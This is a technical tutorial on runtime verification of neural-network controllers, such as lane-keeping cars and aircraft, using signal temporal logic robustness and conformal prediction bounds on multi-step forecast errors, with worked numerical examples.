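# Runtime verification of learned controllers using prediction error bounds

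## What is checked at runtime, and the tools the check needs

A learned controller is a control program trained on data, such as a neural network that steers a car from camera images. Runtime verification means checking a system against a precise requirement while the system operates. In the predictive version, a model forecasts the system's next states and a monitor evaluates the requirement on the forecast. Forecasts can be wrong, so engineers first measure the forecast errors on recorded runs and convert them into a margin. The monitor uses this margin to compute a lower bound on how well the present run will meet its requirement. The bound can fail, but the probability of failure is no higher than a limit the engineers chose beforehand.

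In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) developed this scheme and tested it on a simulated fighter aircraft and a simulated car. To their knowledge, they gave the first formal guarantees for a predictive monitor that accepts ordinary neural-network predictors and assumes nothing about the distribution of runs. Proving anything about the verdicts of earlier predictive monitors required an exact model of the system or strong assumptions about the predictor.

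### Why a good offline result leaves the present run open

Offline verification takes place before deployment. Its classical tools, model checking and theorem proving, cover every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system, but they are very hard to apply to learned controllers. Nobody has a good equation for what a camera returns, and when a neural network acts repeatedly inside a control loop, the analysis's approximation errors compound from step to step. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library for runtime monitors, suggests that static safety assurance for such systems may be impossible and at best takes a great deal of resources.

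Statistical methods get further. Engineers record or simulate many runs and infer from them that at least some large share of all runs, say 99%, is safe. That figure describes the whole population of runs, so it is the same for a car in the centre of its lane as for one already sliding towards the edge. Raising the figure makes bad runs rarer but no easier to recognise. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), makes the same argument starting from 99.9%.

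In a simulated example from the 2023 paper by Lindemann and colleagues, a system must keep its value between 0 and 3 from time 150 to time 250. Over all runs, it does so with probability 0.5, which doesn't help predict the outcome of any single run. By time 100, however, the first hundred states of a run have been observed, and a neural network that extrapolates from them can predict with much more confidence whether that run will meet the requirement.

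The same gap appears in lane keeping, a less artificial setting. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) compared four neural-network lane-keeping controllers offline in CARLA, a driving simulator, and showed how to pick the least risky one for each of five requirements. Some runs still broke the requirement, and Lindemann and colleagues gave this as their reason for returning to the case study with a runtime monitor.

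A runtime monitor can work without predicting anything. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) computes an interval of possible scores for a partly complete run. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the standard monitor of this type, which returns true, false or unknown and whose interval covers every possible continuation of the run. Covering every continuation can delay the verdict. For example, a car may be required to stay in its lane for the next ten seconds. Until the ten seconds are over, some conceivable continuation leaves the lane, so the monitor cannot return true before then. It can return false earlier, but typically only once the car has already left the lane.

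Another way to handle the missing future data is to wait for it, as the RTAMT library does. It rewrites a requirement about the next ten seconds as one about the last ten seconds and evaluates it once they have passed. The result is exact but late. The delay matters because monitors are usually part of a larger arrangement called runtime assurance, in which detecting a problem switches the system to a safe fallback controller. With a late result, the fallback can take over only after the car has already crossed the line.

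A monitor that uses prediction can reach a verdict early because it considers only the continuations near the predicted one, instead of every possible continuation. This requires a numerical bound on how far the actual continuation may be from the predicted one, and the verdict then holds with a stated probability instead of with certainty.

### Trajectories, specifications and robustness

A trajectory is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run, $x = (x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$. Each state $x_\tau$ is a list of real numbers. For a lane-keeping car, it might hold the cross-track error (the car's distance from the centre of the lane) and the angle between the car and the lane. Runs differ because starting positions vary and noise disturbs the steering, so the theory treats each trajectory as a random draw from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which need not be known. At the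 current time $t$, the monitor has only the states $x_0, \ldots, x_t$.

A specification is a precise requirement on a trajectory, usually written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. Its smallest building block is the predicate, a condition $h(x) \geq 0$ on the state $x$ at one time. For example, the predicate with $h(x) = 2.25 - |c|$ requires the cross-track error $c$ to be at most 2.25 in magnitude. Larger specifications combine predicates with "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", the last two over a stated time interval.

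A specification splits trajectories into those that meet it and those that don't. This is too coarse for monitoring, since a car that stays two hand-widths from the line gets the same verdict as one that grazes it. STL therefore comes with a score called robustness, which goes back to Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and to Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). Robustness here does not mean resistance to adversarial inputs. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the simple example of a control signal that must never rise above 1.1. A run that peaks at 1.052 has robustness +0.048, and one that peaks at 1.298 has robustness −0.198.

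The score $\rho^{\phi}(x, \tau)$ of a specification $\phi$, evaluated on trajectory $x$ from time $\tau$, follows from the structure of $\phi$:

| Specification | Robustness at time $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| predicate $h(x) \geq 0$ | $h(x_\tau)$ |
| not $\phi$ | $-\rho^{\phi}(x,\tau)$ |
| $\phi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of $\rho^{\phi}(x,\tau)$ and $\rho^{\psi}(x,\tau)$ |
| $\phi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two |
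| always $\phi$ during $[a,b]$ | minimum of $\rho^{\phi}(x,\tau')$ over $\tau'$ from $\tau+a$ to $\tau+b$ |
| eventually $\phi$ during $[a,b]$ | maximum of $\rho^{\phi}(x,\tau')$ over the same times |

(STL also has an "until" operator, whose score combines a maximum with minimums in the same spirit.)

Everything that follows relies on the fact that **positive robustness implies satisfaction**, meaning that if $\rho^{\phi}(x, \tau) > 0$, the trajectory meets $\phi$. This follows from the rules in the table. "And" and "always" take a minimum, which is positive only if every entry is positive. "Or" and "eventually" take a maximum, which is positive if at least one entry is. The rule for "not" flips the sign, so negative robustness implies violation. A score of exactly zero is inconclusive, because when $h(x_\tau) = 0$ the predicate holds and its negation does not, yet both score zero. A monitor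 should therefore require a score strictly above zero.

These rules can be nested. One requirement that Lindemann and colleagues put on their simulated car is that whenever $|c|$ reaches 1.25, a five-second stretch with $|c|$ at most 1.25 must begin within the next five seconds. To score recovery at time $\tau$, the check finds the smallest value of $1.25 - |c|$ over each five-second stretch that starts within the next five seconds, then takes the largest of these minimums. The score of the whole requirement at $\tau$ is the larger of this number and $1.25 - |c_\tau|$, which measures how far the car is from needing to recover.

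The size of a robustness score depends on how the engineer writes $h$. For example, $2.25 - |c|$ and $10\,(2.25 - |c|)$ define the same predicate, but the second gives ten times the robustness. The magnitude is therefore meaningful only relative to a fixed choice of $h$, although the sign stays the same across formulations.

### A car, a lane and three steps

The calculations from here on use an invented example in which a car must keep its cross-track error $c$ within 2.25 of zero for the next three time steps. The threshold comes from the CARLA study, where the main safety requirement was $|c| \leq 2.25$ once the car had been driving for ten seconds. With $h = 2.25 - |c|$, the specification is "always $h \geq 0$ during the next three steps", and the robustness is the smallest of the three values of $h$.

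Two runs are under way, and a model has predicted the size of the cross-track error for each:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Predicted robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, predicted cross-track error | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | |
| Run A, $h$ | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.65 | **0.65** |
| Run B, predicted cross-track error | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | |
| Run B, $h$ | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.65 | **0.45** |

The word "error" has two meanings here. Cross-track error is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, while prediction error is how far the model's forecast is from what the car goes on to do. The figures in the table are forecasts of cross-track error, with no information yet about their prediction error.

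Both runs have positive predicted robustness, so if the forecasts were perfect, both cars would stay in their lanes. Run A has the wider margin, but it is drifting outwards and is closest to the line at step 3, whereas run B is closest at step 1 and then recovers. Predictions tend to be less accurate further ahead, so run A may not keep the wider margin once the uncertainty is included.

### How far ahead the predictor has to reach

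Such forecasts come from a trajectory predictor, a function that takes the observed states $x_0, \ldots, x_t$ and returns estimates $\hat{x}_{t+1}, \ldots, \hat{x}_{t+H}$ of the next $H$ states. Lindemann and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network for sequences, but their theory applies to practically any function. Because the predictor forecasts states rather than verdicts, engineers can change the specification without retraining the predictor. Joining the observed states to the predicted ones gives a complete predicted trajectory $\hat{x}$, and applying the robustness rules to $\hat{x}$ gives the predicted robustness.

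The number $H$ is the prediction horizon, and the specification determines it. Every specification with bounded time intervals has a formula length $L$, the number of steps after its starting time that can matter to its score. A predicate looks only at the present, so its length is 0. "And" and "or" take the longer of their two parts. "Always" and "eventually" over $[a,b]$ add $b$ to the length of whatever stands inside them, so nested intervals add up: the phrase "within five seconds, a stretch of five seconds" reaches ten seconds ahead. If the specification takes effect at time $\tau_0$ and the current time is $t$, the last state that matters is $x_{\tau_0 + L}$, and the predictor has to cover

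$$H = \tau_0 + L - t$$

steps.

How $H$ changes over a run depends on $\tau_0$. Some specifications start at time zero and apply to the whole run. The requirement that the system stay between 0 and 3 from time 150 to time 250 is one example, with $\tau_0 = 0$ and $L = 250$. Its horizon $H$ is 150 steps at time 100, 50 steps at time 200, and zero at time 250, when the robustness is known. Other specifications start afresh at each check, so $\tau_0 = t$ and $H = L$ throughout the run. In the aircraft experiment of 2023, the requirement was an altitude of at least 750 metres for the next 200 steps, so $H$ was 200, or two seconds at 100 samples a second. The lane example also has $\tau_0 = t$, with $L = H = 3$.

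### From past errors to a bound: split conformal prediction

A predicted robustness of 0.65 means little unless we know how wrong such predictions tend to be. Conformal prediction derives an error margin from past errors without assuming any form for their distribution. A neural network's errors over many steps may not follow a normal distribution, so a margin read off the tail of a fitted normal curve could be wrong.

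The method starts from a calibration set: $K$ recorded trajectories that played no part in training the predictor. For each one, engineers let the predictor see the run up to time $t$, compare its forecast with what happened next, and boil the comparison down to a single number, the nonconformity score, which is larger the worse the forecast was. Call these scores $R^{(1)}, \ldots, R^{(K)}$. The run now under way has a score as well, $R^{(0)}$, but nobody can compute it yet because it depends on states that lie in the future. The aim is a number $C$ with

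$$P\big(R^{(0)} \leq C\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the failure probability, chosen in advance.

The recipe takes one line. Sort the $K$ scores from smallest to largest and let $C$ be the $p$-th smallest, with

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The proof assumes only that the $K+1$ scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Informally, nothing distinguishes the new run from the recorded ones. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the condition is slightly weaker than independence. For example, the cards in a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card appears only once.

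Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal, and rank all $K+1$ of them together, the unknown $R^{(0)}$ included. By exchangeability $R^{(0)}$ is as likely to come first as second or last; each rank from 1 to $K+1$ has probability $1/(K+1)$. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces the method's freedom from distributional assumptions to this point, since the rank of $R^{(0)}$ is uniform whatever the distribution of the scores themselves. Now suppose $R^{(0)}$ has rank $p$ or lower. Then at most $p-1$ calibration scores are smaller than it, so it cannot exceed the $p$-th smallest calibration score, which is $C$. If its rank is above $p$, at least $p$ calibration scores are smaller, and it does exceed $C$. So $R^{(0)} \leq C$ happens exactly when the rank is at most $p$, and the probability of that is

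$$\frac{p}{K+1} = \frac{\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil}{K+1} \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The bound still holds when scores are tied. If we break ties at random, the rank is uniform again, and a tie with $C$ still counts as $R^{(0)} \leq C$, so ties can only raise the probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes random tie-breaking in the calculation, which makes the probability exactly equal to the chosen level.

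When $K = 19$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $p = 19$, so $C$ is the largest of the 19 calibration scores. The new score exceeds $C$ only if it is the largest of all 20 scores, which has a probability of 1 in 20. With 18 calibration runs, the formula still gives $p = 19$, but there are only 18 scores, so the convention is to set $C = \infty$, which is valid but useless. A finite bound needs $K \geq (1-\delta)/\delta$, which means at least 19 runs for $\delta = 0.05$, 99 for $\delta = 0.01$ and 999 for $\delta = 0.001$.

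The lane example uses $K = 200$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the values from the CARLA study. Then $(K+1)(1-\delta) = 201 \times 0.95 = 190.95$, which rounds up to

$$p = 191.$$

The bound is the 191st smallest of the 200 scores. If no scores tie, it holds with probability $191/201 \approx 0.9502$. Using the 190th score, because 190 is 95% of 200, would give a probability of $190/201 \approx 0.945$, just short of the target. The "+1" is needed because the new run's score is ranked along with the other 200. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, express the same correction by adding an infinite score to the list in place of the unknown one and then taking the ordinary $1-\delta$ quantile.

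The exchangeable units are whole runs, so $K$ counts trajectories, and a single recording with 10,000 time steps contributes only one score. Successive states within a run are not exchangeable, because a car that is far from the centre now will probably still be far from it a tenth of a second later.

The scores also have to come from runs that the predictor has not trained on. A network fits its training runs better than new ones, so its errors there would be too small and the new run would stand out. Engineers therefore split their recordings, which gives the "split" method its name, and train on one part and calibrate on the other. Lindemann and colleagues had 1,000 simulated drives for each lane-keeping controller and used 700 for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. Once the predictor is fixed, the same formula turns every run into a score, and, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction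 for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the scores are then exchangeable because the runs are. The proof does not depend on the quality of the predictor. A poor predictor produces large scores and therefore a large $C$, so the bound still holds but may be too loose to be useful.

Conformal prediction can also verify a controller offline, without a predictor. The 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues applies it to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. For 228 time steps, the pole's angle must stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of its origin. The score of each calibration run is the negative of its true robustness, so an upper bound on the score gives a lower bound on robustness. With $\delta = 0.05$, that lower bound averaged about 0.113 over 500 repetitions and hardly changed as the calibration set grew from 100 runs to 500. This is a comfortable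 margin, since the angle term can never exceed 0.2. However, the bound is the same for all future runs and does not change if the pole begins to sway.

The bound can adapt to the run in progress only if the score measures the error of a prediction about that run. The indirect method ("Turning state errors into a bound on robustness") measures how far the predicted states were from the true ones, while the direct method ("Bounding the error of the predicted robustness itself") measures how far the predicted robustness was from the true robustness. In both methods, the $1-\delta$ is an average over runs and calibration sets. The section "Reading the guarantee correctly" explains how much this guarantees about any single run.

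## Predicting several steps ahead and bounding the errors over the whole horizon

A monitor with a horizon of $H$ steps needs a forecast of the state at each step and an error radius around that forecast within which the true state should lie. The probability that the true state lies within the radius at all $H$ steps must be at least $1-\delta$, because a single bad forecast can make the monitor miss a violation. The size of the radii depends on the type of predictor and on how engineers combine the errors from different steps.

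### Repeating a one-step model or predicting every step at once

An iterated predictor maps the current state to the next one, and engineers apply it repeatedly to its own output until they have $H$ forecasts. A multi-output predictor returns all $H$ forecasts at once. Lindemann and colleagues used a multi-output predictor for their aircraft and car, a network whose last layer outputs the whole predicted trajectory.

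Small errors compound when a one-step model takes its own predictions as input. Suppose a state is multiplied by 0.9 at every step, but the model has learned a factor of 0.95. Starting from 1, the true states are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, while the forecasts are 0.95, 0.903 and 0.857. The error grows from 0.05 to 0.093 to 0.128 because each forecast after the first starts from a value that is already wrong.

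A multi-output predictor avoids this problem because it never uses a forecast as an input, but it has many more coefficients to learn. For a linear system with two measured quantities and one control input, a one-step model has 6 coefficients, since each of the two predicted values depends on two measurements and one input. A model with a separate linear forecast for each of the next 20 steps, with all 20 inputs available to each forecast, has 880 coefficients, and the same recordings determine them less precisely.

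In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked out which effect matters more in linear systems with Gaussian noise. They also analysed a compromise, a one-step model with coefficients chosen to minimise the error over all $H$ steps. The ranking of the three models depends on whether the measurements contain the full state.

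When the system is fully observed, the ordinary one-step model is the most accurate of the three predictors. For all three, the part of the squared error that more data can remove shrinks like $1/N$ when the number of recorded time steps $N$ is large. The constant in front of $1/N$ is smallest for the one-step model, larger for the compromise, and largest for the multi-output predictor. In a fully observed system, the future depends on the past only through the present state. The one-step model has this structure built in and the multi-output predictor does not, so the gap between them grows with the horizon $H$. The one-step model's errors still compound, but its few coefficients are accurate enough to keep the effect small.

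The ranking reverses if the measurements are noisy or leave out part of the state and the predictor uses only the latest one. Suppose the state again shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, apart from random disturbances, and the sensor noise has the same variance as the state. On average, half of any reading is then noise. After a reading of 2, the best estimate of the state is 1, and the best forecasts of the next three readings are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A one-step model fitted to the readings has a coefficient of 0.45, which is 0.9 halved to allow for the noise. Its first forecast, 0.9, is correct. Its next two, $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.41$ and 0.18, are too low because the model keeps halving its input, although its inputs are now its own forecasts, which contain no sensor noise.

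No amount of data removes this error, which can also go in the other direction. In one example from Somalwar and colleagues, the true system decays by a factor of 0.9 per step, but the one-step model's estimate settles at 0.99, so its forecasts decay far too slowly. The multi-output predictor fits each step separately and has the lowest remaining error of the three. Simulations of a small nonlinear system, with 200 datasets of 300 observations and horizons from 5 to 25, gave the same two rankings.

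These results don't settle the choice for a neural network that receives the whole observed history, because it can partly reconstruct what the latest measurement leaves out. They do suggest that a multi-output network was reasonable for the aircraft, whose simulation has 16 state variables, while the network received only past altitudes. Engineers can train both types and compare them on held-out runs. Those runs must not come from the calibration set, because picking the predictor with the smallest calibration errors would make those errors too low an estimate of its errors on new runs.

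### What a poor predictor costs

The proof of split conformal prediction does not depend on the predictor's quality, so even a very poor predictor gets a valid bound. For example, a predictor might always forecast a cross-track error of zero. Its prediction error at any step is then the car's distance from the centre of the lane. If the 191st smallest of 200 such distances is 1.9, the next car will be within 1.9 of the centre at that step with probability at least 95%. This bound is valid but no more informative than an offline check, because every car gets the same forecast and the same radius.

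A better predictor does not raise the coverage. If no scores tie, the probability is $191/201$ for both the absurd predictor and an excellent one. But the excellent predictor's radius might be 0.2 instead of 1.9, which makes it possible to tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

The argument requires the predictor to stay fixed. If engineers retrain it after calibration, they have to calibrate again, because the recorded errors came from the old predictor.

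### Why 95% at each step is not 95% over the horizon

The simplest way to get $H$ radii is to calibrate each step separately. For each step $\tau$, engineers compute the distance between the predicted and the true state in every calibration run, and take the $p$-th smallest distance as the radius. Each radius on its own then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, but different runs can fail at different steps, so the probability that all $H$ radii hold in the same run can be lower than $1-\delta$.

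In the lane example, with 200 calibration runs and $p = 191$, nine runs exceed the radius at step 1, nine at step 2 and nine at step 3. If they are the same nine runs each time, 191 runs stay within all three radii. If they are all different, 27 runs exceed at least one radius and only 173 stay within all three. The probability that a new run exceeds at least one radius can therefore range from about 5% to about 15%, depending on how often large errors at different steps occur in the same run.

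The problem gets worse as the horizon grows. If failures at different steps were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ over 3 steps and $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ over 20. Real prediction errors are not independent, because a forecast that is far off at one step is usually still off at the next. The true probability therefore tends to be lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the separate radii alone. *The Simulacrum* (2026), a paper on neural forecasting, also warns that intervals built step by step can contain the full path much less often than their nominal level.

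Coverage at a single step is enough for some tasks, but others require the error bounds to hold at every step simultaneously. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) gives two examples of the latter: cloud engineers who plan maintenance around a 24-hour forecast of processor load, and dam managers who schedule water releases over a week. Runtime monitoring also requires this. A car violates "always stay in the lane" if it leaves the lane at any step, so the robustness bound for that rule is guaranteed only if the prediction error stays within its radius at every step.

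### Dividing the failure probability among the steps

In their 2023 paper, Lindemann and colleagues solved the problem by giving each step a smaller failure probability, $\bar\delta = \delta/H$. The justification is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here, the events are failures of the individual radii, so

$$P(\text{some radius fails}) \leq \sum_{\tau=1}^{H} P(\text{radius } \tau \text{ fails}) \leq H \cdot \frac{\delta}{H} = \delta.$$

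This holds however the errors depend on each other. In the lane example, $\bar\delta = 0.05/3$, and the rank rises from 191 to

$$p = \lceil 201 \times (1 - 0.05/3) \rceil = 198.$$

At most two of the 200 calibration runs can now exceed the radius at any one step, so at most six can exceed a radius anywhere in the horizon.

The price is data. A finite bound with failure probability $\bar\delta$ needs $K \geq (1-\bar\delta)/\bar\delta$ calibration runs. Substituting $\delta/H$ for $\bar\delta$ gives

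$$K \geq \frac{1 - \delta/H}{\delta/H} = \frac{H}{\delta} - 1.$$

| Horizon $H$ | Minimum $K$ for $\delta = 0.05$ | Minimum $K$ for $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 99 |
| 3 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 199 | 999 |
| 20 | 399 | 1,999 |
| 50 | 999 | 4,999 |
| 200 | 3,999 | 19,999 |

With fewer runs, at least one radius is infinite. The 200 calibration drives of the CARLA study would support a horizon of at most ten steps at $\delta = 0.05$. Recordings are slow to collect because the simulator runs in real time, and Lindemann and colleagues lacked the data to apply their indirect method to the car.

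Meeting the minimum does not make the radii small. At exactly $K = H/\delta - 1$, the radius at each step is the largest error in the whole calibration set. The aircraft experiment had 5,680 calibration runs and a horizon of 200 steps, well above the minimum of 3,999. Even so, the formula gives

$$p = \lceil 5681 \times (1 - 0.05/200) \rceil = 5680,$$

so one freak run out of 5,680 was enough to set the radius at a step.

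The Šidák correction, a common refinement of the union bound, helps little. It sets each step's failure probability to $1-(1-\delta)^{1/H}$, which is exact if failures at different steps are independent. For $H = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.01695, compared with 0.01667 under the union bound. The union bound is so conservative mainly because failures at neighbouring steps tend to occur in the same runs, and the Šidák correction doesn't account for this either.

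### One score for the whole run

Dividing $\delta$ by $H$ is unnecessary if each run contributes a single score that covers all its steps, such as the largest error over the horizon. If the largest error is at most $C$, so are the others, and one application of conformal prediction with the full $\delta$ bounds them all.

Used in this plain form, the maximum gives every step the same radius. Errors usually grow with the distance ahead, so the last steps determine the maximum and the early steps get a radius that is much too wide for them. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, therefore divide the error at each step by a constant $\alpha_\tau > 0$ that reflects how large errors at this step tend to be. The score of calibration run $i$ in what they call Variant I is

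$$R^{(i)} = \max_{\tau} \frac{\|x_\tau^{(i)} - \hat{x}_\tau^{(i)}\|}{\alpha_\tau},$$

where $\tau$ runs over the $H$ predicted steps and $\|\cdot\|$ is the distance between the true and the predicted state. Let $C$ be the $p$-th smallest score, with $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ as before. The new run's score is at most $C$ exactly when its error at every step is at most $C\alpha_\tau$. So the radii $C\alpha_\tau$ hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Nineteen calibration runs are enough for a finite bound at $\delta = 0.05$, whether the horizon is 3 steps or 200.

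For $\alpha_\tau$, Zhao and colleagues take the largest error at step $\tau$ over a separate set of runs, such as the ones used to train the predictor. (Their paper is mainly about distribution shift, which requires a larger $C$. The formulas here are for the case without shift.)

Suppose that in the lane example the largest errors on the separate runs are

$$\alpha_1 = 0.25, \quad \alpha_2 = 0.5, \quad \alpha_3 = 0.875.$$

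A calibration run with errors of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35 has ratios of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so its score is 0.6. Another run, with errors of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.50, scores 0.88 because of its first step, although its error there is the smallest of the three in absolute terms. Suppose that the 191st smallest of the 200 scores is $C = 0.8$. Multiplying by the constants gives the error radii:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
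|---|---|---|---|
| Step constant $\alpha_\tau$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Error radius $0.8\,\alpha_\tau$ | **0.2** | **0.4** | **0.7** |

With probability at least 95%, the predicted cross-track error is off by no more than 0.2 at the first step, 0.4 at the second and 0.7 at the third, with all three bounds holding in the same run. The plain maximum would have given the same radius at every step, at most 0.7 and probably close to it. That would be worse for run B, which comes closest to the line at step 1, where the predictor is most accurate.

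The constants must not come from the calibration runs. If $\alpha_\tau$ were the largest calibration error at step $\tau$, every calibration score would be at most 1, while the new run's score could be higher. The new run would then no longer be interchangeable with the calibration runs, which the proof requires.

The constants can be computed from training runs, even though a network's errors on them are too small, because only the ratios between the constants matter. Halving all of them doubles every score and therefore doubles $C$, which leaves the radii unchanged. If the ratios are wrong, for example because one unusually large error inflates $\alpha_3$, the third radius will be wider than necessary, but the bound still holds. Using the standard deviation or the median absolute deviation of the errors reduces this risk, because these depend less on single runs.

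### Choosing the step weights by optimisation

The constants in the method above come from a rule of thumb. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, compute them by optimisation instead. They multiply the prediction error $R_\tau$ at each step $\tau$ by a weight $w_\tau$, which corresponds to $1/\alpha_\tau$ because Zhao and colleagues divide by the constant $\alpha_\tau$. The score is the largest of $w_1R_1, \ldots, w_HR_H$, and the radius at step $\tau$ is $C/w_\tau$.

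Their procedure splits the calibration set in two. On the first part, it looks for non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the $1-\delta$ quantile of the scores as small as possible. If the weights didn't have to sum to 1, setting them all to zero would make every score zero. With this constraint, every optimal weight is positive as long as the predictor is never perfectly right, so all radii stay finite. The procedure then fixes the weights and applies ordinary conformal prediction to the second part to get $C$. Because the second part is not used to choose the weights, the guarantee holds even if the optimisation finds poor weights.

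Because each score contains a maximum, the exact optimisation problem needs a yes-or-no variable for every step of every run to mark which step has the maximum. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that dropping these variables leaves the optimal value unchanged. The resulting problem is a linear complementarity program, which has linear constraints plus conditions that one of two quantities must be zero. In their pedestrian experiment, it took 0.2 seconds to solve on average, against 0.5 seconds for the exact version.

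That experiment, from 2023, used simulated pedestrians and a network that predicted 20 positions over the next 2.5 seconds. It used 50 of its 646 calibration runs to choose the weights and the rest to compute $C$. With a target of 95%, the true path stayed within all 20 radii in 95.6% of test runs, averaged over 100 repetitions. The union bound raised this to 99.5%, but only by using much larger radii. At $\delta/20$ and about 600 runs, $p$ is the rank of the largest score, so each radius is again the largest error in the calibration data.

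A second experiment, predicting an aircraft's altitude over 25 steps, gave 95.3% against 99.3%, but the radii shrank less than for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the difference to the tails of the error distributions. If a few runs have very large errors, the radius is much larger at the 99.75% quantile than at the 95% quantile, so avoiding the higher quantile reduces the radius more.

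In the aircraft experiment, using 400 instead of 100 of the 1,000 calibration runs for the weights made the radii slightly smaller but left fewer runs for computing $C$. The coverage therefore varied a little more between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage points instead of 0.8.

The quantity that the optimisation minimises has a less obvious side effect. Since the radius at each step is $r_\tau = C/w_\tau$ and the weights add up to 1,

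$$C = \frac{1}{1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + \cdots + 1/r_H}.$$

Minimising $C$ therefore means maximising the sum of the reciprocals, so shrinking an already small radius lowers $C$ much more than shrinking a large one. The lane radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 give $C = 0.112$, while radii of 0.15, 0.4 and 1.5 give 0.102. If both sets covered the same share of runs, minimising $C$ would select the second, although its last radius is more than twice as large. The second set would be useless for run A, which is closest to the line at step 3. Engineers who know which steps matter most to their specification may do better with a different objective, and the guarantee still holds as long as they fix the weights before the final calibration.

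### Joint bounds in more recent work

The largest normalised error remains a common choice of score. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) applies it to four pretrained forecasting models on six datasets, with a horizon of 96 steps and a coverage target of 90%. With a constant scale, the bands contained the whole 96-step path in 88.3% to 89.5% of cases. With a scale based on each model's candidate forecasts, they did so in 90.0% to 90.2%, but were about a fifth wider on average. The coverage guarantee does not strictly apply here, because the calibration examples overlap in time or follow one another within the same series and so are not exchangeable. The slight shortfall with the constant scale therefore does not contradict the theory.

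Some predictors output many possible future paths instead of one. For these, *Foundation Model Forecasts* describes a version of the same idea that uses no calibration runs. Engineers compute the centre and spread of the sampled paths at each step. They then find each path's largest deviation from the centre, in units of the spread, and use the $1-\delta$ quantile of these deviations to set the width of the band. The band adapts to the current run, widening when the sampled paths diverge. However, it describes the spread of the model's samples, not the model's errors, so *Foundation Model Forecasts* recommends calibrating on held-out data wherever a formal guarantee is needed.

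*The Simulacrum* trains a network to output a band directly, with a loss equal to the worst quantile error over all steps of the horizon. The bands cover whole paths well on average over the range of simulated processes used in training. Engineers would still have to check the band for a particular car against its recorded runs.

All the guarantees for separate runs assume that engineers can record the system many times from the start, but a wind farm has only one long history. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) presents a joint method that works with a single series, provided that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The method's score divides the squared error at each step by the recent average squared error at the same distance ahead, then averages these ratios over the horizon. When computing the quantile, the method gives more weight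 to past moments that resemble the present one, so the region can widen in conditions where forecasts have been unreliable before.

Dependence between successive moments weakens the guarantee. He and Yang bound how far coverage can differ from the target, and their bounds depend on how quickly the series' dependence on its past values fades. Averaging also gives loose limits for a monitor that needs a radius at each step. If the average ratio over 20 steps is at most 2, a single ratio can be as high as 40, so the error at that step can be $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ times its usual size. Bounding the average prevents errors this large from occurring at every step at once, but bounding the largest normalised error limits each step more tightly.

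### Worst-case bounds from set-membership identification

Conformal radii have a small probability of failing to bound the prediction error. Set-membership identification, an older approach from control engineering, gives radii that always bound the error if its assumptions hold. Its basic form assumes that the system is linear with unknown but constant coefficients and that the noise never exceeds a known limit.

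Take a system with one state,

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \leq 0.1,$$

where $a$ is unknown. Every recorded transition rules out some values of $a$. If the state went from 1.0 to 0.85, then $a$ must lie between 0.75 and 0.95, since any other value would require more noise than the limit allows. If it also went from 2.0 to 1.84, then $2a$ lies within 0.1 of 1.84 and $a$ is between 0.87 and 0.97. Together, the two transitions leave the range from 0.87 to 0.95.

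To predict from a current state of 1, engineers combine every remaining value of $a$ with every permitted sequence of noise and keep the lowest and highest results at each step. The next state must lie between 0.77 and 1.05, the one after that between 0.57 and 1.10, and the third between 0.40 and 1.14. The error radii, measured from the middle of each range, are 0.14, 0.26 and 0.37.

These radii hold in every run and at all steps at once, so there is no failure probability to divide by $H$. They also don't require exchangeable runs. Two transitions from one recording were enough here, and further measurements can only narrow the range for $a$. The method can also expose a false assumption. A transition from 1.0 to 1.2 would require $a$ to be at least 1.1, which contradicts the other two transitions and proves that either the linear model or the noise limit is wrong. The absence of such a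 contradiction does not confirm the assumptions, because a false noise limit can go undetected for a long time.

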